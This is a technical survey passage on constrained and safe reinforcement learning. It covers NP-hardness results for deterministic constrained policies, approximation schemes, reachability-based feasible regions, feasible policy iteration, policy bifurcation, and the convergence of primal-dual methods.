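Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The proof shows that a special case of this problem is deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start, which is itself NP-hard.

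One way to see the connection is to let each point of the network be a state and each link an action. The agent gets a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 whenever it is at the starting point. A stationary deterministic policy always leaves a point by the same link, so it either returns to the start every k steps or never returns. If it returns, its discounted total is 1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γᵏ). With four points and γ = 0.5, the possible totals are:

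| Route | Return and cost |
|---|---|
| Never returns to the start | 1 |
| Loop of 4 steps (Hamiltonian cycle) | 1.067 |
| Loop of 3 steps | 1.143 |
| Loop of 2 steps | 1.333 |

A cost limit of 16/15, or about 1.067, rules out the shorter loops, so the best deterministic return is 16/15 if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle and 1 if it does not. A stochastic policy can reach 16/15 without such a cycle, for example by taking a two-step loop with probability 0.25 each time it is at the start and otherwise leaving for good.

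Two later papers have similar results. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) proves that it is NP-hard to find a stationary deterministic policy with the lowest total discounted cost among those that reach a target with the highest possible probability. *Hamiltonian Cycles and Subsets of Discounted Occupational Measures* reduces the search for a Hamiltonian cycle to a search for particular corners of a polytope of occupancy measures. The polytope is convex and its equations are known, but this does not make those corners easy to find.

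In the network example, it is easy to find a feasible policy and hard to find the best one. Finding a feasible policy is always easy with a single expected-cost constraint, because ordinary dynamic programming finds a policy with the lowest expected cost, and that policy can be deterministic. If it exceeds the limit, no policy is feasible. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that a "feasibility" problem with a single cost is NP-hard for deterministic policies, but its policies must also reach a target return, which acts as a second constraint.

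### Charging each number to one of two budgets

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter limit called an anytime constraint, which requires the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every step with probability one. With a car's fuel, for example, driving has a positive cost, refuelling has a negative one, and the budget is the capacity of the tank. If no cost is negative, the running total never falls, so the constraint is the same as an almost-sure limit on the cumulative cost.

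Randomising does not help under an anytime constraint. Given any feasible stochastic policy, the agent can instead choose, after each history, the action with the highest expected return among those the policy might take. It then reaches only histories that were possible under the original policy, so it stays within budget, and its return is at least as high.

For problems with one budget, McMahan and Zhu use the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The process has a single state, and at each step the agent takes or leaves one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. Leaving every item is a feasible policy, but finding the best policy is NP-hard.

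The same construction shows that rounding the best stochastic policy under an expected-cost constraint can miss the best deterministic policy. Suppose the items have weights 3, 2 and 2 and values 5, 3 and 3, and the limit is 4. The linear program's solution always takes the first item and takes the second with probability 1/2, for a return of 6.5. Dropping the second item leaves a return of 5, but the best deterministic policy takes the second and third items for a return of 6.

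With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The process again has one state and one step per number. At each step the agent must charge the number to budget A or budget B, and each budget is half the sum of the list.

For the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 2, each budget is 4. There are 16 ways to charge them, including these:

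| Charged to | Total for A | Total for B | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| B, B, A, A | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes |
| A, B, A, B | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | No |
| A, B, B, B | 3 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | No |

The two totals add up to 8, so if neither exceeds 4, both equal 4 and the agent has found an equal split. Conversely, any equal split gives a feasible policy. The first two rows are the only feasible choices. If the numbers were 5, 1, 1 and 1, no choice would be feasible. An algorithm that always found a feasible policy when one exists would therefore solve the partition problem.

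If the agent chooses each action without regard to its earlier choices, its policy consists of four probabilities, and the feasible set contains only two opposite corners of a four-dimensional cube. An agent that remembers its first choice can randomise that choice and then complete the matching split, so a path of feasible policies connects the two corners. It still has to find a split first, so finding a feasible policy can be just as hard when the feasible set is connected.

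The same task is trivial for stochastic policies if the limits apply to expected cost. Tossing a fair coin for every number gives each budget an expected cost of 4, and this method works for any list. With a deterministic policy, nothing in the process is random, so the expected cost is the actual cost. Finding a feasible deterministic policy under two expected-cost constraints is therefore also NP-hard.

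Settling for a feasible policy with, say, 1 per cent of the best return does not make the problem easier. Suppose we add a reward of 1 at the last step of the partition example, whatever the agent does. Any algorithm that guarantees a fraction of the best feasible return must then produce a feasible policy whenever one exists, and so must find an equal split. The same argument applies to any algorithm that guarantees a return within a fixed amount of the best, however large the amount.

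### An approximation scheme for one constraint

With one constraint, finding a feasible policy is often easy. For this case, McMahan constructs an approximation scheme that finds a feasible deterministic policy whose return is within ε of the best, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

The algorithm reverses the roles of return and cost. It adds to the state a demand v, the expected return that the agent must still earn, and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. When the agent takes action a in state s, it also chooses a demand v(s′) for each possible next state s′, subject to

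r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ≥ v.

The sum runs over the next states. After computing the lowest cost for every demand, the algorithm picks the largest demand whose cost is within the limit. In the two-decision example, a deterministic policy can meet a demand of 1 at no cost by entering and playing safe, but meeting any higher demand costs 1. With a cost limit of 0.25, the algorithm therefore picks a demand of 1.

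There may be exponentially many possible demands, so the algorithm rounds them down to multiples of a small number. Rounding affects only the return, so the resulting policy still meets the cost constraint exactly. Choosing the demands for all the next states at once is as hard as a knapsack problem, so the algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums as well.

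The scheme requires a cost that one can compute backwards through time and, within each step, by combining the next states one at a time. Expected costs meet this condition because they are weighted sums, and almost-sure and anytime costs meet it because they are maxima. The scheme also requires the largest reward to be polynomial in the size of the problem to guarantee an error of at most ε, or nonnegative rewards to guarantee an error of at most a fraction ε of the best return.

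McMahan shows that efficient approximation is possible for anytime constraints, almost-sure constraints, and deterministic policies under an expected-cost constraint. He describes the last case as having been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's proof. Unlike the policies in Feinberg's proof, McMahan's may depend on the history, which the demand v summarises, so his scheme does not find near-optimal stationary policies of the kind in the network example.

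A polynomial-time algorithm can still take very long to run. The bound on the running time is proportional to H⁷S⁵A/ε³ for H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of at most 1. With 10 steps, 10 states, two actions and ε = 0.1, this expression equals 2 × 10¹⁵. McMahan gives a faster variant and leaves open whether a much better scheme exists.

The scheme does not extend to several constraints, because of the partition proof. It also does not extend to chance constraints on the cumulative cost. According to McMahan, Xu and Mannor showed that finding a feasible policy is NP-hard with even one such constraint. This does not contradict the exact method of Schmid and colleagues for unsafe states, because their flag only doubles the number of states, whereas a cumulative cost can take exponentially many values.

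### Allowing small violations

Because satisfying the constraints exactly is the obstacle, McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, lets a policy's cost exceed each limit by up to ε. His algorithm finds such a policy with a return at least as high as the best possible under the original limits. It handles expected-cost, almost-sure, anytime and chance constraints, and mixtures of them. For a chance constraint, it relaxes both the budget and the allowed probability of exceeding it by ε.

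Here the agent's state includes a cost budget, which the agent divides among the possible next states, as it did with demands in the earlier algorithm. The running time is polynomial if the number of constraints is fixed and the costs are polynomially bounded. For m constraints with costs between 0 and 1, the bound is proportional to H⁶ᵐ⁺¹S⁴ᵐ⁺²A/ε³ᵐ. With 10 steps, 10 states and ε = 0.1, each additional constraint multiplies the bound by 10¹³. McMahan also proves that finding a policy that satisfies every constraint to within ε is NP-hard if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even as slowly as a fixed root of that size.

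In the partition example, relaxing both budgets from 4 to 4.5 makes no difference, because a whole-number total of at most 4.5 is at most 4. If the numbers have hundreds of digits, a tolerance of 0.5 is tiny compared with the costs, and the algorithm takes exponential time. But a tolerance of 1 per cent of the budget requires only a nearly equal split, which is easy to find.

If even a small violation is unacceptable, one can run the relaxed algorithm with every budget reduced by ε, so that any overrun stays within the original limits. McMahan and Zhu propose this for anytime constraints. It works well if some good policy leaves at least ε of each budget unused. In the partition example, no policy leaves anything unused, so reducing the budgets to 3.9 leaves no feasible policy. Even when a feasible policy remains, the return can drop sharply, for example when the only rewarding action uses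 the whole budget and any reduction rules it out.

The NP-hard cases with a fixed number of anytime constraints and moderate costs are therefore those with almost no slack. If every budget has room to spare, an algorithm can find a feasible policy in polynomial time.

### When memory makes the problem easier

Allowing small constraint violations does not always make the problem tractable if the policy class is too narrow. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require that, after every history the agent can reach, the expected future cost stay within a limit that depends on the current state.

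In their example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3. There it can take an action with reward 1 and cost 1, or do nothing. The limit on expected future cost is 0 in state 1 and 1 in states 2 and 3. A stationary policy acts the same way in state 3 regardless of where the agent started, so it can never take the rewarding action without violating the limit in state 1, and any feasible stationary policy has a return of 0. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the action only after starting in state 2, for an expected return of γ/2.

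Gan and Mandal prove that finding a near-optimal stationary policy for such problems is NP-hard. Their result holds for some fixed tolerances on both the return and the constraint violation, whereas the partition proof depends on a tolerance that is tiny compared with the costs.

For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm with small errors in return and cost. It approximates the set of return-cost pairs the agent can achieve from each state. While acting, the agent keeps one target pair and updates it after every step instead of storing the whole history. Searching policies with memory is easier than searching only stationary ones, even though there are many more of them. Similarly, searching all stochastic policies is easier than searching only the deterministic ones.

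### Worst cases and problems in practice

An NP-hardness proof shows that no algorithm solves every instance quickly, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. It does not show that typical instances are hard. McMahan and Zhu acknowledge that worst-case analysis "may be too pessimistic" and suggest studying average cases, or worst cases with slightly perturbed costs.

McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm shows which instances are easy. It includes the cumulative cost in the state, and its running time is proportional to the number of different totals that the agent can encounter. If the only cost is 1 for entering an unsafe state and the budget is 0, the only permitted total is 0 and the algorithm is fast. It also runs in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed and each cost has few digits. Computers store numbers with fixed precision, so this technically covers every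 real system, but McMahan and Zhu warn that the algorithm can still require too much computation. With one constraint, 100 steps and 32 bits of precision, their bound on the number of different totals is about 860 billion.

They tested the algorithms on knapsack problems with values and weights drawn at random between 0 and 1. The exact algorithm took about a minute with 15 items. A relaxed version, which lets the cost exceed the budget by up to 10 per cent, took about 2 seconds with 100 items. In a separate test with 10 to 50 items, they ran a strict version, which uses a reduced budget so that the cost never exceeds the original one. The best return lies between the returns of the relaxed and strict versions, and these were close even in the worst of ten trials at each size. So the sharp drop in return that is possible in theory did not occur, although these problems had only one state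 and one constraint.

The hard cases remain hard for an agent that learns from experience. A computer that knows the model could simulate the environment for the agent, so an agent that always learned a feasible policy in polynomial time could be used to solve the partition problem in polynomial time. If training finds no feasible policy, there may be none, or the algorithm may have missed one.

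## Constraints that must hold in every state

A state-wise constraint requires a policy to be safe from every state in a given set, not only on average over starting states. No policy is safe from a state where an accident is already unavoidable, so the first task is to identify those states.

### Safe now and safe from now on

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car's current state is safe because it has not hit anything. But even with full braking, it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s.

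*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes safety with a function h of the state, where h(s) ≤ 0 in safe states. The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which h stays at or below zero for as long as the agent follows that policy. The largest feasible region contains every state from which at least one policy can achieve this. For the car, this region consists of the states in which the obstacle is at least v²/10 away. A policy that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs twice the distance, so its feasible region is smaller.

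### The worst violation ahead

The paper represents these regions by the worst value of h that lies ahead:

V_h^π(s) = the maximum of h(sₜ) over all steps t ≥ 0, starting from s and following π.

A policy's feasible region is the set of states where this function is zero or less, known as its zero sublevel set. Choosing the best policy for each state gives the optimal function V_h*, whose zero sublevel set is the largest feasible region. For the car, let h be minus the distance to the obstacle, so that h is positive once the car has passed the obstacle's position. At 20 m/s the values are:

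| Distance to obstacle | Worst h, full braking | Worst h, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −60 | −20 |
| 50 m | −10 | +30 |
| 30 m | +10 | +50 |

A long safe stretch cannot offset a single collision here, as it could in an average. The function also has a recursion. If s′ is the next state, then

V_h^π(s) = max{h(s), V_h^π(s′)},

because the worst moment is either now or later. For V_h*, the agent picks the action that makes V_h*(s′) smallest. An agent that always did so would be as safe as possible but would ignore reward, and the car would brake for every obstacle on the horizon. Only at the edge of the region does the agent need its safest action.

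The recursion holds for the true function, but other functions satisfy it too. If h never exceeds 100, for example, a function that equals 100 everywhere is a solution. Learning algorithms therefore often use a discounted version. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, a method for controlling humanoid robots, train a network towards

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V(s′)},

with V(s′) estimated for a low-harm next action. This equation has a single solution, but the solution can differ from the true worst violation. Suppose that h is −1 for the next n steps and +1 from then on. The true value is +1, while the discounted value works out as 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative once n reaches 69, so a state 69 steps from a certain violation counts as feasible. Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat the learned value as a practical estimate and not as a formal certificate.

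### From two edges to one

Requiring safety from every state changes the shape of the feasible set of policies. In the two-decision example, requiring zero expected cost only from the start leaves the left and bottom edges of the square, which together are not convex. Requiring it from every state adds a constraint at the second state, where the expected cost is q, so q must be 0. Only the bottom edge remains, and it is convex.

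The lost policies are those with p = 0 and q > 0, which never enter the second state. Dropping them does not lower the best return.

The same happens in any problem with finitely many states and actions. An action is allowed if every state it can lead to lies in the largest feasible region. An agent that starts in the region and takes only allowed actions never leaves it, so it stays safe. An agent that sometimes takes any other action may reach a state from which no policy can guarantee safety. A policy is therefore safe from every state in the region exactly when it takes only allowed actions there. If two policies never take an action, neither does their average, so the feasible set is convex in policy coordinates as well as in occupancy coordinates.

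This argument depends on the limit being zero. With a limit of 0.25 on expected cost from every state, the feasible set in the two-decision example is the rectangle q ≤ 0.25. But if entering the second state also had a cost of 0.2, the constraint at the start would be p(0.2 + q) ≤ 0.25, and the boundary would be curved again.

When the limit is zero and the region is known, the agent can remove the forbidden actions and solve the rest as an ordinary unconstrained problem. This problem needs no multiplier and has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A safety filter does the same thing as the agent acts, by replacing forbidden actions. Zhang and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would lead out of the region and always substitutes one that does not. They apply an earlier theorem to show that a policy trained through such a filter on reward alone can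 reach the constrained optimum from every state in the region.

Their own filter is a neural network and only approximates this. In simulation, a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom had to walk while keeping its body out of a protected area. It achieved a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the return it had without the filter. If no action satisfies the learned condition, for instance after a hard push, the filter moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. The robot then falls away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

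### Why the region is hard to find

The largest feasible region is easy to find when there are few states and their transitions are known. One starts with all the safe states, deletes those with no action guaranteed to keep the system among the remaining states, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round deletes at least one state or ends the search.

The list is usually long. For example, a robot described by 12 variables, each rounded to 10 values, has 10¹² states. In the partition problem of the previous section, the state must include the running totals of both budgets, and the starting state belongs to the region exactly when an equal split exists. Computing the region for that problem is therefore NP-hard, even though the feasible policies form a convex set once the region is known.

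*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* learns the feasible region and the policy together. It gives each state its own multiplier λ(s), computed by a second network, and adds λ(s) · V_h^π(s) to the loss. In a state where an accident is unavoidable, V_h^π(s) stays positive under every policy and the multiplier would grow without bound, so the method caps it. If a state's multiplier reaches the cap, an accident is probably unavoidable from that state. The penalty there outweighs the reward, so training pushes the policy to reduce the violation. If the possible starting states cover the largest feasible region, every policy that satisfies the constraints has that whole region as its feasible region.

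### Constraints that look too few steps ahead

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the task's constraint from the one the algorithm uses. The task's constraint, which they call real-time, covers every future step. The algorithm's constraint, which they call virtual-time, covers finitely many steps of an imagined future. The designer can choose any virtual-time constraint that is at least as strict as the real-time one at the current step.

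A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the algorithm's constraint from there. It is endlessly feasible if such a policy also exists at every later step. The two can differ when the constraint covers too few steps. In the car example, full braking from 20 m/s takes 40 metres, of which the car covers 17.5 in the first second. A planner that checks only the next second would accept any distance above 17.5 metres. A planner that checks the next four seconds requires the full 40, because the car takes four seconds to stop.

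Yang and colleagues demonstrate this on an emergency braking task. One controller uses model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. With a horizon of five steps and no extra condition on the last step, it pursued its objective for too long. By the time the danger appeared in its plans, it braked as hard as it could but could not avoid the violation. The problem disappeared with a long enough horizon.

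Incomplete training is another cause. A reinforcement learning policy trained for 50 steps satisfied its constraint at first, but then entered a state from which it violated the real constraint. After 10,000 training steps, the policy's trajectory stayed safe.

The theory suggests making the initially and endlessly feasible regions equal, then making the initially feasible region as large as possible. A constraint on V_h does this in one step, because V_h already summarises the whole future. This design rule does not determine how well an algorithm can carry out the computation.

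### Feasible policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration alternates between computing the current policy's return from each state and switching to better actions. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2023) adds a step that computes the policy's feasible region. Inside this region, the updated policy takes the action with the highest return among those that keep the agent inside, while outside it the policy takes the safest action regardless of return.

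"Safest" refers to a feasibility function, which is zero inside the region and positive outside. One choice is the constraint decay function

F^π(s) = γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. A state one step from a violation has F = γ, and a state from which the policy stays safe forever has F = 0. Choosing the next state with the lowest F delays the violation as long as possible, and if some next state is already in the region, it avoids the violation altogether. The recursion for F multiplies by γ at each step, so it has only one solution.

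By the main theorem, in finite problems with deterministic transitions, the region never shrinks, the return never decreases within the current region, and the distance between F^π and the best possible F shrinks by at least a factor of γ per iteration. The first part follows from the update rule. The new action is at least as good as the old one if the agent then follows the old policy, and repeating the argument at each later step shows that the new policy is at least as good throughout.

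The car example illustrates how quickly the region grows. Suppose the initial policy always brakes at 2.5 m/s² and each step lasts one second. At 20 m/s, its region begins at a distance of 80 metres. One second of full braking takes 17.5 metres and slows the car to 15 m/s, and gentle braking then takes another 45 metres to stop it. The region after one iteration therefore begins at 62.5 metres or less. The same calculation gives at most 50 metres after two iterations, 42.5 after three and 40 after four, which is the physical limit. The region may grow faster than this, since the new policy can also brake hard at every later step.

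More generally, after k iterations the policy keeps an agent that starts anywhere in the largest feasible region safe for at least k steps. If an agent following a deterministic policy has not violated the constraint after as many steps as there are states, it never will, because it is already repeating the same states. The number of iterations needed to reach the largest region is therefore at most the number of states.

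The guarantee for return is weaker at the beginning. It covers convergence only to the best return possible without leaving the initial policy's region, and a random initial policy may have no region. Yang and colleagues point out that one can treat any later policy as the initial one, so the guarantee improves as the region grows.

The theorem no longer applies with neural networks, but the experiments follow the same pattern. On four control tasks (following another car, keeping a lane, a pendulum and a quadrotor), episodes started from a grid of states in the feasible region. Feasible policy iteration violated no constraint in any of these episodes, over three random seeds. CPO, which enforces an expected-cost constraint at each update, violated the constraint in every lane-keeping episode. PPO with a learned multiplier violated it in 8.7 per cent of lane-keeping episodes, and SAC with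 a learned multiplier failed in 8.9 per cent of quadrotor episodes. On four robot navigation tasks, feasible policy iteration had close to zero violations, but not zero.

### Policies that have to jump

The convexity result above applies to policies that assign probabilities to actions. Many controllers instead output a single number, such as a steering angle, that varies continuously with the state. For these policies, a state-wise constraint can split the feasible set or leave it empty.

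A car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road from a lateral position y between −1 and 1, and must steer by at least 0.5 to the left or right to get past. A feasible continuous policy must steer in the same direction from every position, because switching direction would take the steering angle through zero somewhere in between. The feasible continuous policies therefore form two separate pieces, one for each direction. Averaging equal left and right steering angles gives zero, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. Averaging the two policies as probability distributions keeps the car safe, because it then steers left or right with equal probability.

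A steep but continuous policy fails from only a small fraction of starting positions. If the steering angle changes by at most 100 units per unit of y, the dangerous interval is at least 0.01 wide, or 0.5 per cent of the starting positions. Such a policy can satisfy a 1 per cent limit on the probability of collision, but it violates a constraint that must hold from every state.

Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that in some problems no continuous policy is feasible. The theorem assumes that the system's motion changes smoothly with state and action, and that the agent has to reach a goal area by a fixed time. It also assumes that the starting states contain a loop, such as a ring of positions around an obstacle, that cannot shrink to a point without crossing an unsafe area, and that every loop in the goal area can shrink to a point.

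The proof follows the ring through time. Under a continuous policy, agents that start close together stay close together over a short time, so the ring moves and stretches but never breaks. If every agent avoids the obstacle, the ring never crosses it. At the deadline the whole ring lies in the goal area, where it can shrink to a point. This would shrink the original ring to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible. A feasible policy must therefore break the ring somewhere by giving two neighbouring states clearly different actions. Zou and colleagues call this a bifurcated policy.

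The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, suggesting that a hole in the free space is enough to require a discontinuous policy. But on the road, where every car starts on the same side of the obstacle, a policy of always passing on the left can be both continuous and feasible. Another theorem in the paper covers return in this case. If the best trajectories pass the obstacle on both sides, no continuous policy can produce them all. The driving tests appear to be of this kind. The trained continuous policies collided in them, but this does not show that every continuous policy must collide.

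Zou and colleagues let a policy jump between actions by using a network that outputs several weighted candidate actions and takes the one with the largest weight. Each candidate varies smoothly, but a small change in the state can alter which one has the largest weight. They started a simulated car 1 centimetre to the left of the centre line, on it, and 1 centimetre to the right. The new policy switched sides abruptly and avoided the obstacle, while a standard continuous policy steered too little near the centre and violated the constraint. Both had seemed safe when evaluated from random starting positions. A wheeled robot moving at 0.3 m/s gave the same result. With the continuous policy, it avoided a box when it started to one side but hit it when it started from the centre.

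### The safety paradox

Feasible policy iteration depends on an accurate estimate of F, which the agent learns from violations. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this creates a "safety paradox", in which a safer policy produces fewer violations and so its estimate of F gets worse. The worse estimate then makes the policy less safe.

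Their proof considers an agent that estimates F(s) by running K episodes from s and averaging γᴺ. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of N. The expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ.

Both terms grow with σ, and the second also grows with μ. A safer policy raises μ. A second theorem shows that it also raises σ, assuming that the state is far from a violation, both policies will eventually violate the constraint from there, and each step moves closer to a violation with probability at least a half. A trajectory passes through a series of stages on its way to the violation, and a safer policy returns to earlier stages more often, which makes the trajectory longer and its length more variable.

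A random walk makes this concrete. The agent moves one step towards a violation with probability p and one step away otherwise, starting 10 steps from it. With γ = 0.97, the results are:

| p | Mean of N | Standard deviation of N | F | Relative error from one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.69 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 35 | 0.30 | 61% |
| 0.51 | 500 | 1118 | 0.10 | 157% |

The last column is the typical (root-mean-square) error. Yang and colleagues use the same walk, but they multiply the variance of a single stage by L² for L stages. Since the stages are independent, the factor should be L, as in the table. The variance still grows as the policy gets safer, so their conclusion holds.

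The theorems show that an upper bound on the error grows, which doesn't mean the error does. In the random walk, the relative error does grow, but the bound is very loose. At p = 0.6, the bound's second term is about 510 per cent however many episodes the agent runs, while the actual error with 100 episodes is about 6 per cent. The absolute error from a single episode rises from 0.05 to 0.19 between the first two rows and then falls to 0.16. From a state where the policy never violates the constraint, every episode gives the correct value of zero. The paradox is therefore about policies that are nearly safe, and experiments are needed to show how much it matters in practice.

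The proposed remedy is to train a second policy that tries to violate the constraint. (The paper calls it a dual policy, but it is unrelated to the dual problem of Lagrange multipliers.) When more than 95 per cent of recent samples look feasible, the second policy collects half of the data, so the total amount stays the same. Its samples don't follow the main policy's distribution, so the algorithm weights each one by how likely the main policy would have been to take the same actions. These weights are products over many steps and can shrink to nearly zero, so a further constraint keeps the two policies similar.

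Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks with five random seeds each. The table compares the method with the same algorithm without the second policy. Cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Cost without | Cost with | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
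| Point robot, push a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5351 | 5270 |

Averaged over all 14 tasks, the method had the lowest cost of the nine algorithms compared, and its return nearly tied for the highest. On the pushing task, however, the costs varied by more than 0.5 between seeds, and an algorithm with a fixed penalty had a slightly lower average cost, 0.38. On the goal task, SAC with a learned multiplier also reached a cost of 0.09, but its return was only 14.7.

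Other measurements fit the proposed explanation. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1 per cent of the stored data on nearly all tasks. Adding it raised that share about tenfold on most of them, and the errors in the estimated feasibility function clustered much more tightly around zero on the four tasks where Yang and colleagues measured them. However, too many deliberate violations did harm. Using the second policy whenever more than half of the samples looked feasible, rather than more than 95 per cent, raised the average cost nearly sevenfold across eight tasks, possibly because the data then differed too much from what the main policy would have collected.

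The algorithm counts a state as feasible when its estimate of F is at most 0.1, so it can misclassify states even when the estimate is accurate. With γ = 0.97, the states it counts as feasible include those from which a violation is certain but at least 76 steps away. The method also needs a simulator, since the second policy is meant to cause accidents.

### Regions not known in advance

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem where data on successes is scarce. The agent has to stay safe under as many starting conditions as possible, with no separate reward. These conditions can include the weather or brake strength as well as the initial state.

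Training on random conditions seldom covers the rare ones that are difficult but feasible. Training on the worst condition fails if no policy can satisfy the constraints there. For example, if a car is bound to skid in an extreme snowstorm, every policy scores the same and the agent learns nothing. It would be better to train on the worst feasible condition, but this requires knowing which conditions are feasible.

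If transitions are deterministic, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible. An unsafe run does not prove that the condition is infeasible, because a better policy might have stayed safe. A weak policy therefore discovers few feasible conditions, so it has little to train on and stays weak.

So and colleagues train a classifier on a mixture of stored conditions that some earlier policy survived and results from the current policy. An infeasible condition never produces a safe run, so an ideal classifier gives it a score of zero. If the current policy fails at a condition that an earlier one survived, but 90 per cent of the training examples there are stored successes, the classifier still gives it a score of 0.9. The agent then practises on three kinds of conditions: ordinary random ones, difficult ones that the classifier considers feasible, and ones that it does not yet consider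 feasible, which allow the known feasible region to grow.

In one task, a one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a gap between two platforms. The classifier soon marked the flat ground as feasible, and the agent then spent about a third of its practice on the gap, which it eventually learned to handle. Across the simulated tasks, So and colleagues report that their method had over 50 per cent more coverage of difficult conditions than the best earlier method. They could not compute the true feasible region, so they counted a condition as feasible if any tested method survived it. Conditions that no method survived therefore do not affect the scores. Removing either kind of targeted practice lowered performance on a driving task.

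The method relies on deterministic transitions. If chance affects the outcome, a policy that fails one time in ten will still usually produce a safe run, so one safe run no longer proves that a condition is feasible.

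## Convergence and sample-size theorems for each kind of algorithm

An algorithm for an expected-cost constraint produces a sequence of policies, each of which may lie inside or outside the feasible set. Primal-dual methods repeatedly cross the set's boundary, constrained policy optimisation follows a linear approximation of the boundary, and barrier methods are designed to stay inside the set. These differences affect which guarantees one can prove and how safely the agent behaves during learning.

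### Primal-dual methods circle the optimum

A primal-dual method updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. In the standard version, which Müller and colleagues use as their baseline, each step is

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) · exp(η · Qₖ(s, a)),

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η · (V_c(πₖ) − ξ), cut off at 0 and at a maximum λ_max.

Here η is the step size, and Qₖ(s, a) is the expected total of r − λₖc if the agent takes action a in state s and follows πₖ afterwards. The symbol ∝ means the new probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Actions with a high combined reward become more likely.

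In the two-decision example, suppose that the agent always enters, so that it only has to learn q. Let x = ln(q/(1 − q)). Each step then adds η(2 − λ) to x and η(q − 0.25) to λ. For very small steps, the quantity

(λ − 2)²/2 + ln(1 + eˣ) − 0.25x

never changes, because the two updates have exactly opposite effects on it. The pair (q, λ) therefore moves around a closed loop centred on the solution, q = 0.25 and λ = 2, without getting any closer. If it starts at q = 0.5 and λ = 2, q swings between 0.5 and about 0.08 forever. Larger steps make the loops widen.

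The average does converge. λ returns to its starting value after one full loop, so its rises and falls cancel and the average cost is exactly 0.25. More generally, as long as λ stays below its maximum, the violations over K steps add up to at most (λ_{K+1} − λ₁)/η, so the average violation is at most λ_max/(ηK). The average return approaches the optimum because, over the same sequence of multipliers, the policy update does nearly as well as any fixed policy would have done, including the best feasible one.

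### How violations cancel

Many theorems about primal-dual methods bound a weak form of regret, which adds up V_c(πₖ) − ξ over all the policies used in training and lets negative terms offset positive ones. Suppose the agent in the example repeatedly takes the risk in one episode and plays safe in the next three. The violations are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. The returns are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, the constrained optimum. The weak regret for both return and cost is therefore zero after every fourth episode, although a quarter of the policies are as unsafe as possible.

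Cost regret, which counts only the positive terms, grows by 0.75 every four episodes. If it grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, violations must become rare or small. For example, if cost regret is at most K^0.5, at most K^0.5/ε episodes can have a violation of ε or more. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta asked in 2020 whether a primal-dual method could achieve sublinear growth. Methods that solve a new linear program in each episode were already known to achieve it, but they need a lot of computation when there are many states.

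No method can avoid every violation in an unknown environment without further assumptions. As Müller and colleagues point out, an agent that knows neither the costs nor the transitions cannot tell that an action is unsafe before trying it.

### Damping the loops

Regularisation, which an earlier section introduced as a way to remove ties between policies, also stops the circling. The policy update uses r − λc − τ ln π as its reward, and the multiplier update first shrinks λ by the factor 1 − ητ. In the example, the steps for x and λ become

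η(2 − λ − τx) and η(q − 0.25 − τλ).

The two new terms act like friction on a pendulum and pull the pair inwards to a single resting point.

Ding and colleagues prove this for problems with one constraint, assuming that the algorithm can compute returns and costs exactly. Let Φ be the distance to the resting point, measured by the KL divergence between the policies plus half the squared difference between the multipliers. After t steps, leaving out constants,

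Φ ≤ e^(−ητt) · Φ₁ + η/τ.

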